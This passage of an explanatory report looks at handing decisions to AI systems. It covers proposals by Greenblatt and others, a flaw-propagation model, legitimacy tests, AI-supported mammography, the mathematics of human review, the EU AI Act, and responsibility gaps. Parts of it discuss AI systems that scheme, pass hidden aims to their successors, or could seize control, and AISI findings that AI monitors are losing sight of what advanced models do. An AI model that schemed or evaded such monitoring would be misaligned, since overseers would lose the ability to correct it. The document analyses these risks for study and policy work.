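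Greenblatt advises handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Smarter systems would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. Systems no smarter than top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. If people need several months to prepare the handover, a system that works 500 times as fast as people rather than 20 times saves little time. Greenblatt worries that companies will keep training more powerful models and put off the handover because it sounds more frightening than further training.

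### Whether each generation improves the next

The first systems would not have to be perfect. If they were good enough, they could make the next generation wiser and more trustworthy, and that generation could do the same for its successors. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference".

A simple model shows what the hope depends on. Suppose each generation removes a share *r* of the serious flaws it inherits and introduces *a* new ones. If one generation has *F* flaws, the next has:

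(1 − *r*)*F* + *a*

Over many generations, the number of flaws approaches *a*/*r*, where *a* is the number of flaws each generation adds and *r* is the fraction of existing flaws it removes. If the first system has 10 flaws and each generation removes half and adds two, the number falls to 7, then to 5.5, and settles near 4. If each generation removes only a tenth, the number rises towards 20. In the long run, skill at finding flaws matters more than how many flaws the first system has.

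Some flaws reduce *r* itself. A schemer would have no reason to remove its own hidden aims and might build them into its successor. An honest system with poor judgement could pass on a mistake it didn't recognise. The model also leaves out the possibility that one disastrous decision ends the process before a later generation can correct anything.

Finding flaws takes time, and rivals may keep advancing in the meantime. Greenblatt calls the extra work of keeping the systems trustworthy a tax on capability work. Suppose a company needs six months of research to build systems that could stabilise the situation, and a rival that ignores safety is three months behind. A tax of 50 per cent adds three months, which uses up the company's lead. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible or ten times as large as the capability work, though it should eventually become small. The systems might gain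 time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them.

If the basin doesn't exist, people could delegate other work to AI systems, but not the work of making further delegation safe. They would need a different plan, such as a pause of several decades for human research. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, and finds it more plausible that the basin is very hard to reach than that there isn't one.

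Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that the systems manage the risks at more than 90 per cent, given a good start and about a month's lead. This estimate doesn't cover the whole plan, because it leaves out the chance that a company wrongly believes it has made a good start. If good and bad starts were equally likely and bad ones always failed, a 90 per cent chance of success after a good start would mean a 45 per cent chance overall.

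### A comparison with human oversight

Other safety researchers judge a handover by whether AI systems would do the remaining work more safely than people overseeing it would. On this view, a handover improves safety if the systems meet two conditions. They must be more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters to the task. They must also be more trustworthy, meaning that they are about as safe as they appear and will remain at least as safe as those people until the task is finished. Neither condition requires the near-perfect agreement on values that the formal result on delegating every decision does.

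An AI system's capability is easier to test than its trustworthiness. To test capability, a developer could leave two recent years of safety research out of a system's training data and see whether the system rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to test because the delegated task may involve the equivalent of years of work, and no practical test lasts that long. Copies of one system may also fail together, because a bad argument that persuades one of them can persuade them all.

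Human oversight can become nominal without anyone removing it. If AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day that would each take a person four hours, they do as much work as 5,000 people working eight-hour days. A researcher who approves that work can know very little about it. Human overseers also leak secrets and make mistakes, so keeping them is not necessarily safer.

But the test compares only two ways of running the same project. If the project has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe under human oversight and a 20 per cent chance under AI systems, the handover is safer, but a government could still reasonably decide to stop the project.

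### Too early and too late

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects most of the people in charge of AI programmes to make two opposite mistakes. It expects them first to hand off trust too early, for instance by letting AI systems automate AI research and bringing them into the armed forces when the evidence cannot rule out scheming. It then expects them to hand off decisions too late, keeping people in the loop long after their involvement mostly slows things down. For a time, AI systems might run their own data centres and be able to seize control, while people refused to let them handle problems that the systems could solve much better than people could.

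The group is not confident about this forecast, and its comparison with a nonprofit board shows why. The board might completely trust a candidate for chief executive to obey it always and never resist dismissal, but still not hire them because they would take far more risks than the board wants. Similarly, people might trust an AI system not to seize power but still not want it to choose their policies, so a long delay between the two handoffs could be sensible.

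The reader who found the idea of a trust handoff unclear also objected that nobody could prove such a forecast wrong. The post says that in an ideal world people might never hand off trust, because AI systems would watch one another. But it also counts a network of systems from different companies that monitor one another as a trust handoff. One person could therefore oppose handing off trust and another could call it inevitable while both have the same arrangement in mind.

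The reader also doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels clearly like handing off trust. That would make it hard in practice to settle conditions beforehand, because the conditions need an identifiable moment at which they apply. The reader suggested asking how much oversight there is, what checks and balances exist, and how far power is concentrated in one system. A regulator could set limits on some of these without agreement on when a handoff occurs.

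### The case for morally reflective AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay also argues that these systems should reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities. Almost every past society committed serious wrongs that it accepted as normal, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

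Bentham's Bulldog would delegate decisions to AI systems only once they meet six conditions. There must be strong evidence that they are not scheming. They must be good at moral philosophy, and willing to revise their values instead of locking them in. Their preferences must be coherent and change only for good reasons. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they receive, which for most decisions means immensely more intelligent than people. They must also have made lower-stakes decisions well, such as those in running a company, and then advised people on high-stakes decisions for a time.

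Greenblatt would hand AI development and strategy to systems about as capable as the best human experts and keep the long-run decisions about values with people, whereas Bentham's Bulldog would wait for vastly superior systems and then give them most of those decisions too.

Skill at moral philosophy is probably the hardest condition to verify. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests, but philosophers don't agree on the answers, so a survey might show only that they find the system's arguments impressive. The systems are also supposed to hold some moral views that people reject. If a system recommends something that nearly everyone finds repugnant, people would have difficulty telling whether it has discovered a moral truth or is misaligned.

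Critics also object that most people would lose their say over the future without agreeing to it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space. The essay also cites an estimate that there could one day be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and argues that human control might disenfranchise them. However, voters can remove a representative, and the argument about digital minds depends on their being conscious and on AI systems treating them better than people would.

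Giving digital minds the vote could also help whoever trains them, since a company might create millions that vote as it wishes. Bentham's Bulldog proposes to prohibit powerful AI systems that serve one organisation's narrow interests, and to require leading models from different companies to agree on a plan. Agreement would make it harder for one company to take over, but it does less to show that the plan is good, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

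On irreversibility, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can also lock in harmful institutions, so leaving power with them is not obviously less risky. The essay recommends a legal process for people to take decisions back. But people who keep power now can still hand it over later, whereas they can take it back from much more capable systems only if those systems cooperate. The legal process therefore offers little protection if people were wrong to judge the systems aligned, which is when they would need it most.

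Bentham's Bulldog also opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The comparison works well for questions with an agreed aim, such as how to stop an epidemic, but less well for questions about what people should want, because chess players already agree on what counts as winning.

### Who could authorise the transfer

A company's board can let AI systems design its next model, because research is the company's own business, but it can't delegate powers it doesn't have. Greenblatt expects that managing outside risks would normally require staying ahead of rivals in industrial and military strength as well as in AI. No board has the authority to run a country's defence or sabotage a foreign state, and the people who would bear the risk of failure have not given the board their consent.

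A government has more of the necessary powers. But an official who holds a power under a statute may need the legislature's permission to pass it on, and no legislature can consent for people in other countries. A referendum would give a stronger mandate, but still only from the people of one country. Some researchers think that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without the consent of humanity as a whole, which no institution can currently give.

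Even unanimous agreement at the start might not keep the arrangement legitimate. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) tests a deliberately favourable case in which a single superintelligent system tries to carry out a limited mandate, such as monitoring threats to humanity. People can override or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost applies six requirements from political theory and AI safety, and considers the proposal inadequate if it fails any of them.

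| Requirement | Question | Result in Rost's case |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
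| Institutional resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | Can people demand explanations and impose penalties? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix |

The legitimacy problem arises because the system's advantage comes from reasoning that people can't perform. Better tools might reveal that reasoning, but citizens still might not be able to follow it. The idea of non-domination comes from republican political theory, which holds that someone with a kind master is still unfree if the master could interfere at will. By that standard, people need real power to stop the system even if it behaves well, but the gap in ability between them and the system may make their power merely formal.

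Subsidiarity fails more gradually. If the system does its first job well, legislatures have good reason to give it a second and then a third. Each vote is democratic, but local governments may end up with little left to decide. Resilience fails because so much depends on one system. Rost thinks several systems with different aims could reduce this danger, but did not analyse that arrangement.

In existing institutions, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank can keep its reasoning secret, for example, while a legislature can still question and replace its leaders. Rost argues that with a superintelligent system, several checks would weaken together because they all require people who can judge its work.

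The test's requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, including central banks and the European Commission. Rost uses this to answer the objection that a test built from democratic theory was bound to reject rule by a machine. It shows that the test does not reject everything, but someone who cares only about good outcomes could still refuse to accept the test. That person would need a way to tell whether the outcomes were good, and Rost points out that the AI system might be the only one able to judge the measures people were using.

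Rost's objections apply less directly to Greenblatt's first systems, which would be no smarter than top experts and might give reasons that people could follow. But those systems would build successors to which the objections apply in full. Authorising only the first systems would therefore leave open whether they had authority to hand power to their successors.

### What AI companies delegate now

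Companies already delegate a growing part of AI research to AI systems. According to Faisal, Anthropic told the AI Security Institute that AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) notes that people supervised this work. The same German article reports that OpenAI's researchers each direct almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Even if a researcher could review an hour of agent work in ten minutes, reviewing all of it would take nearly the whole working day.

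People still steer most of the research. AISI's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) explains that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI also reserves deployment decisions for its staff.

The systems remain much weaker at original research than at carrying out instructions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The evaluation used only one technique, so the result is only an early indication of how far the models are from running whole research projects.

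The companies plan to change this division of work. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI systems to soon do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually reading experimental results and reviewing reports. Piper wants governments to regulate the companies. Staff who only read reports might keep no more than formal authority over the research.

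### The proposed Manchester Compact

In late November the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. Faisal reports that they warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

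The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's plan to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The compact has four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to think that AI is a force for good. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

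The principle of permanent human control conflicts directly with what Bentham's Bulldog recommends. Its effect on Greenblatt's plan is less clear, because the AI systems in that plan would make nearly all the decisions but still accept correction from people. If "control" means only a right to object, a government could comply while AI systems chose its strategy and built their own successors. If it means that people must understand and direct the work, companies might have to limit how much research they delegate, and the four aims do not specify that limit.

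## What human review adds to an AI decision

Laws often let an agency automate a decision if a person can review or overrule the result. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents of this kind. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined the word precisely.

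All these human review policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green found little evidence that they can. Green also fears that the promise of human review makes governments more willing to adopt bad algorithms, and that low-level officials then take the blame for the errors.

### The steps of an effective review

To correct a wrong decision, a reviewer must notice that something may be wrong, have enough information and time to work out the right answer, and be free to overrule the system. Reviewers must also leave most correct decisions alone, or they will add more errors than they remove.

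Suppose the benefits agency's system decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2,000 of them wrong, and a caseworker reviews every decision. If caseworkers notice 90 per cent of the errors, find the right answer in 90 per cent of those cases and then overrule the system in 90 per cent of those, they correct about 73 per cent of the errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 1,458 claims. If they are so busy that they notice only 20 per cent of the errors, they correct 324, even though they are as good at finding the right answer and as willing to overrule the system as before.

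The caseworkers also review 98,000 correct decisions. If they mistakenly overrule 1 per cent of these, they add 980 errors. The careful caseworkers still reduce the yearly total from 2,000 to 1,522, but the busy ones increase it to 2,656, which is more errors than the agency would make without review.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overrule. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

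*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

To reduce the number of errors when a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, reviewers must be more than 9 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. They must be more than 49 times as likely if the error rate is 2 per cent, and more than 199 times if it is 0.5 per cent. A more accurate system therefore needs more discerning reviewers, although they have fewer errors to learn from.

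This requirement can be less strict when some errors matter more than others. Suppose the agency sends only refusals to caseworkers, 2 per cent of those refusals are wrong, and it considers a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as a wrongful grant. The ratio then only has to exceed 4.9, and review may be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and showing them the system's confidence and limits when they decide. It also recommends that overruling the system should not harm a reviewer's career. A target for claims processed per hour can cause that harm, because disagreeing with the system takes longer than agreeing.

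Human review doesn't help if the wrong decisions never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems in public services, makes this point after a small experiment in routing one model's outputs to people. The experiment did not observe any reviewers, so it does not show how well they would have done. But if an agency reviews only the claims its system marks as doubtful, its caseworkers have no chance to catch mistakes in the rest.

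### Who has the final say, and how hard people work

The numbers above are based on a fixed level of caseworker diligence. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines how diligence changes when an AI system is introduced. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a principal who can give formal authority to either a person or an AI system.

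In the model, the system finds the principal's best option with probability *m*, at no extra cost. The person has a probability *h* of learning what the options are worth, and *h* depends on how hard they work. The person's interests differ somewhat from the principal's. The person's favourite option gives the principal only a share α of the value of the principal's best option, and the principal's best option gives the person only a share β of the value of the person's favourite. If either the system or the person finds nothing, the other's suggestion takes effect.

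When the system has the final say, a caseworker's effort matters only if the system finds nothing. When the caseworker has the final say, effort also pays off when the system has found something, because the caseworker can replace its suggestion with an option they prefer. With a simple cost of effort, *h*²/2, and a value of 1 for the caseworker's favourite option, they choose:

*h* = 1 − *m* if the system has the final say

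*h* = 1 − β*m* if the caseworker has it

Effort falls in both cases as the system improves, but more slowly when the caseworker has the final say. If the best option is worth 100 to the agency, the agency's expected result is 100 × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*α] when the system has the final say and 100 × [*h*α + (1 − *h*)*m*] when the caseworker does. The table uses α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

| Chance that the system finds the best option | Caseworker's *h* if the system has the final say | Agency's result | Caseworker's *h* if the caseworker has the final say | Agency's result |
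|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90.0 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 40% | 60% | 72.4 | 80% | 80.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 74.4 | 70% | 81.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6 | 60% | 86.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 95.2 | 52.5% | 92.4 |

An agency that gives the final say to a system with a 40 per cent success rate gets worse results than it had without the system, because its caseworkers cut their effort by more than the system contributes. Leaving authority with the caseworkers limits the damage. The agency does better by giving the system authority only when the system's success rate reaches about 88 per cent.

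Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may prefer a less reliable system than the best one available, to keep people alert. The principal may even choose a system whose suggestions its staff dislike, so that they work harder to find alternatives. These results depend on how sharply people cut their effort when the system improves. If their effort barely changes, a better system always improves the outcome.

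The basic model also leaves out wrong answers, which are the errors reviewers are usually there to catch. Its system either finds the best option or reports nothing, so the caseworker can see when extra effort would be useful. A language model nearly always produces an answer, so a caseworker may not know which claims need the extra work.

### What experiments have found

Much of the evidence Green collected came from courts and police forces. Officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention, and they tended to treat black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of an algorithm's errors.

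Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

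The average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One research team found both results with the same experimental design. On bird photographs, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

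This is a problem for laws that rely on human review, because decisions are usually delegated to a system when it is more accurate than people, and that is when reviewers were most likely to make its decisions worse. However, if the law forbids an agency to fully automate a decision, caseworkers using AI should be compared with caseworkers working alone, and on average AI helped them a lot. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

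Most of these experiments used older AI systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also criticizes oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. Results from a half-hour experiment may not apply to a caseworker who has used the same system daily for three years and may have lost some skill in that time.

More recent experiments have had mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people working in teams with two AI systems answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly, while people alone answered slightly more than a third correctly. Someone who always picked the better AI system for each question would have scored about three quarters, so the people contributed something. But they rarely overruled the AI systems. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI answers, and even people who were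 highly confident of their first answer kept it only 38.1 per cent of the time. The teams did better than the earlier research would predict, perhaps because a person who sees two AI systems disagree knows that at least one of them is wrong.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested when people should be involved at all. They gave online participants an incentive to classify statements correctly as true or false, and showed some of them an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants gave confident estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge, and would have been more accurate if they had followed them. They also worked less hard when they saw a confident estimate, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts, but this effect was small, and hiding information to keep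 them alert would not have helped.

The best policy was to let the system decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the system's estimate in those cases added almost nothing. When a person had to make every decision, though, the estimates improved accuracy significantly. A three-level version, like a traffic light, worked about as well as exact probabilities.

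The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026. With the newer model, the best policy still gave people a substantial share of the cases, though much smaller than before, but it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. People's continued role in the best policy is therefore weak evidence that they improve the results. The policy also depends on the AI's confidence reliably tracking its accuracy. If an update made the AI confidently wrong about one kind of claim, the agency would automate those claims even though they needed human review.

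People have more to add when they know something the system doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the choice between assisting people and automating their decisions depends heavily on how much their information overlaps with the system's. Suppose a claimant starts with even odds of qualifying for the allowance, and a doctor's letter raises the probability to 80 per cent. The caseworker reads the letter, then sees a favourable recommendation that the system based on the same letter. If the caseworker treats the recommendation as independent and equally strong evidence, they will become 94 per cent sure without having learned anything new. They might add more by phoning the doctor than by rereading the same sixty pages.

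*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in court, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. It also describes a 2025 finding that some judges outperform the algorithm. How often reviewers overrule a system is therefore a poor measure of their value, and an agency needs to know how often they were right to do so.

### The Swedish mammography trial

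European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system determined how much human reading each scan received.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a screening process in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scans scored 8 or more the system also marked suspicious areas. They read these scans first without the marks, then again with them. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

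*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results from two years of follow-up, including interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
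|---|---|---|
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower, but the statistical range ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore showed that the new procedure was not much worse on this measure, but did not establish that it was better. Some of the additional cancers were in situ, an early stage, and a few of those might never have harmed the patient.

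The system worked well largely because it was good at ranking scans by risk. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of those who scored 10, but found six cancers in the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7. If two radiologists had read every scan, the second would have spent most of their time on women who were almost certainly healthy.

Lång and colleagues also deliberately used AI's influence on people. They expected a high score to make radiologists look harder and a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. This influence is a problem in most settings, but here it directed their attention usefully because the scores were informative. Fifteen of the sixteen radiologists also had more than two years of experience in breast imaging, and only those fifteen could read a scan alone.

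A benefits agency could copy the basic design by assigning two caseworkers to difficult claims and one to the rest, but the feedback would be harder to copy. Radiologists learn from biopsies and later diagnoses which women had cancer, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may give up, and the agency will then never record the error. To get similar evidence, the agency would have to reopen a random sample of refusals and investigate them properly. Even then, investigators would have no equivalent of a biopsy for deciding whether a claimant "unreasonably" declined surgery.

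The result may not carry over to other hospitals either. Radiologists at a single clinic read all the scans, which came from one type of machine, and used one version of one AI product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. Even an update that improves the AI can change which women get a second reader, so a hospital would need to check the procedure again.

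The trial also does not show how much the radiologists added to the AI, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. It compared people and AI together with people alone, and earlier research had already found that such combinations usually do better than people alone. In *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still had to read each scan. That is a fair reading, but the trial does not show that every scan needs a radiologist. At the interim stage, about two thirds of the readings in the AI group were of scans that scored 1 to 7. A health service with too few radiologists might reasonably want a trial of whether those readings are worth the time.

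### When the reviewer cannot see what happened

Someone who oversees an AI agent may have to review hours of actions, whereas a radiologist reviews a few images. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that another AI system usually does most of the monitoring. This second system can examine both the agent's actions and its written reasoning, then block an action or alert a person.

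AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the most advanced models, some faster than AISI had expected. The findings come from AISI's pre-release tests of models.

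If monitors flag a smaller share of harmful actions, human review of agents will get worse even if the reviewers don't. Suppose a monitor flags 95 per cent of harmful actions and a person correctly stops 90 per cent of those. Together they stop about 86 per cent of harmful actions. If the monitor flags only 50 per cent, they stop 45 per cent, and training the person won't help with the cases they never see. A second monitor may help less than it seems to, since AI models tend to make similar mistakes.

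### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, so the article would cover one that decided the warehouse worker's claim. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26, the agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

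The Act covers some steps of an effective review better than others:

| Step | What the Act asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | Reviewers can watch for anomalies and stay aware that they may rely on the system too much | How many errors they should catch |
| Working out the right answer | Reviewers understand the system's limits, can interpret its output, and have suitable training and support | How long they get for each case |
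| Overruling the system | Reviewers can disregard or reverse its output, or stop it | Whether targets at work discourage them |
| Being right more often than wrong | Oversight is effective and aims to reduce risks | How to measure whether it does |

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, focus on the requirement that reviewers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. As far as they know, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The provider must make this awareness possible and can, for example, put a warning on the screen. But many causes of the bias, such as a caseworker's lack of time, are in the workplace, where the provider has little control.

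The duty is also difficult to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on the system, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and there is often no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards companies use to comply with the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act also normally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person missed 30 per cent of false matches and their errors were independent, both would miss only 9 per cent. But they look at the same image and the same suggested match, so they may well make the same mistake.

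An agency could test whether its reviewers improve decisions by mixing past claims with known answers into their normal work. If it planted 200 wrong decisions and 2,000 right ones, it could count how many of each the caseworkers overruled and check whether the ratio was high enough given the system's error rate. Green would require evidence of this kind before an agency adopts an algorithm, along with a public written justification that must be approved through a democratic process. That would take time, and some claimants would wait longer for their money. But an agency that skips the test may be paying hundreds of caseworkers whose reviews make its decisions worse.

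## How errors are attributed and paid for

Even a careful reviewer will miss some wrong decisions. Someone then has to find the cause of the error, establish who is answerable for it, and decide who pays. Whoever is answerable owes an explanation and faces criticism or punishment if the explanation is poor. Whoever pays may be someone else, such as an insurer.

The three tasks can lead to different people, as they did after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. They also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis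 for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

### The records that show a cause

Suppose the benefits agency's AI system wrongly refuses the warehouse worker's claim. An investigator who wants to know why needs records from several places:

| Question | Record | Who usually holds it |
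|---|---|---|
| What evidence did the system have? | The claim file and anything the system looked up | Agency |
| What were its instructions? | Prompts, settings and any safeguards that staff switched off | Agency |
| Which system made the decision? | The exact model version and its update history | Vendor |
| What did it do? | Its output, written reasoning and actions | Agency or vendor |
| What did the reviewer do? | What was on the screen, and for how long | Agency |
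| Who knew about the flaw? | Test results and earlier complaints | Both |

The worker usually has only the refusal letter. Other records may disappear before anyone asks for them. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but appealing unsuccessfully and then finding a lawyer can easily take a claimant longer.

Even complete records may not show what caused an error, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. The investigator would have to run the same claim many times, with and without the suspected flaw. Suppose the current version refuses the claim in 60 runs out of 100, and the version before a faulty update refused it in 20. If the update never turned a refusal into a grant, it caused 40 of the 60 refusals, so there is a two-thirds chance that it caused this one. That would satisfy a civil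 court, which normally requires only that a cause be more likely than not.

If an update to an AI system raised the refusal rate from 20% to 30%, it would cause 1,000 extra refusals across 10,000 similar claims. The chance that it caused any particular refusal would be one in three, so none of the 3,000 unsuccessful claimants could show that it had probably caused theirs. Individual lawsuits are therefore a poor way to correct a small flaw in a system that makes many decisions. To correct the errors, the agency would have to reopen the whole batch of claims.

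### The responsibility gap

An investigator may find the cause and still have nobody to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody can fairly hold any person responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
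2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and users could neither foresee nor prevent.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, the commander did not choose this target, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

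The first premise is too strong if it means that people must foresee the particular outcome. The owner of a dangerous dog can be held responsible for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite. An agency that knows its system gets 2 per cent of 100,000 claims wrong has foreseen about 2,000 wrong decisions, though not which ones. It can be held responsible for accepting that error rate and for how it treats the people affected. The argument is stronger when the kind of harm is new, for example if a system that had previously only misread medical notes began to produce false accusations of fraud.

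Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree, before an army uses an autonomous weapon, to answer for whatever it does. Ministers already accept something like this when they answer to Parliament for officials they have never met. Such an agreement is a good way to ensure that someone will explain an error, resign over it or pay compensation, but it's a poor basis for punishment, since it would be unjust to imprison an official for an act that nobody could have foreseen merely because the official had agreed to answer for it. The person must also be able to refuse to deploy the system, or the agency could assign responsibility to whoever was least able to refuse.

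Responsibility can also be shared. Suppose the vendor released an update with too little testing, the agency installed it unchecked, and a manager set targets that left no time for review. None of them alone caused the wrongful refusal, but each could have done better, and each may blame the others. Courts can reduce this problem for compensation by making the parties jointly and severally liable. The victim can then collect the full amount from any one of them. That party has to recover the rest from the others, which is harder to do with blame than with money.

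These replies narrow the gap Matthias described. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for an act that no one could have foreseen, but a legislature can still decide who must explain it and who must compensate the victim.

### Moral crumple zones

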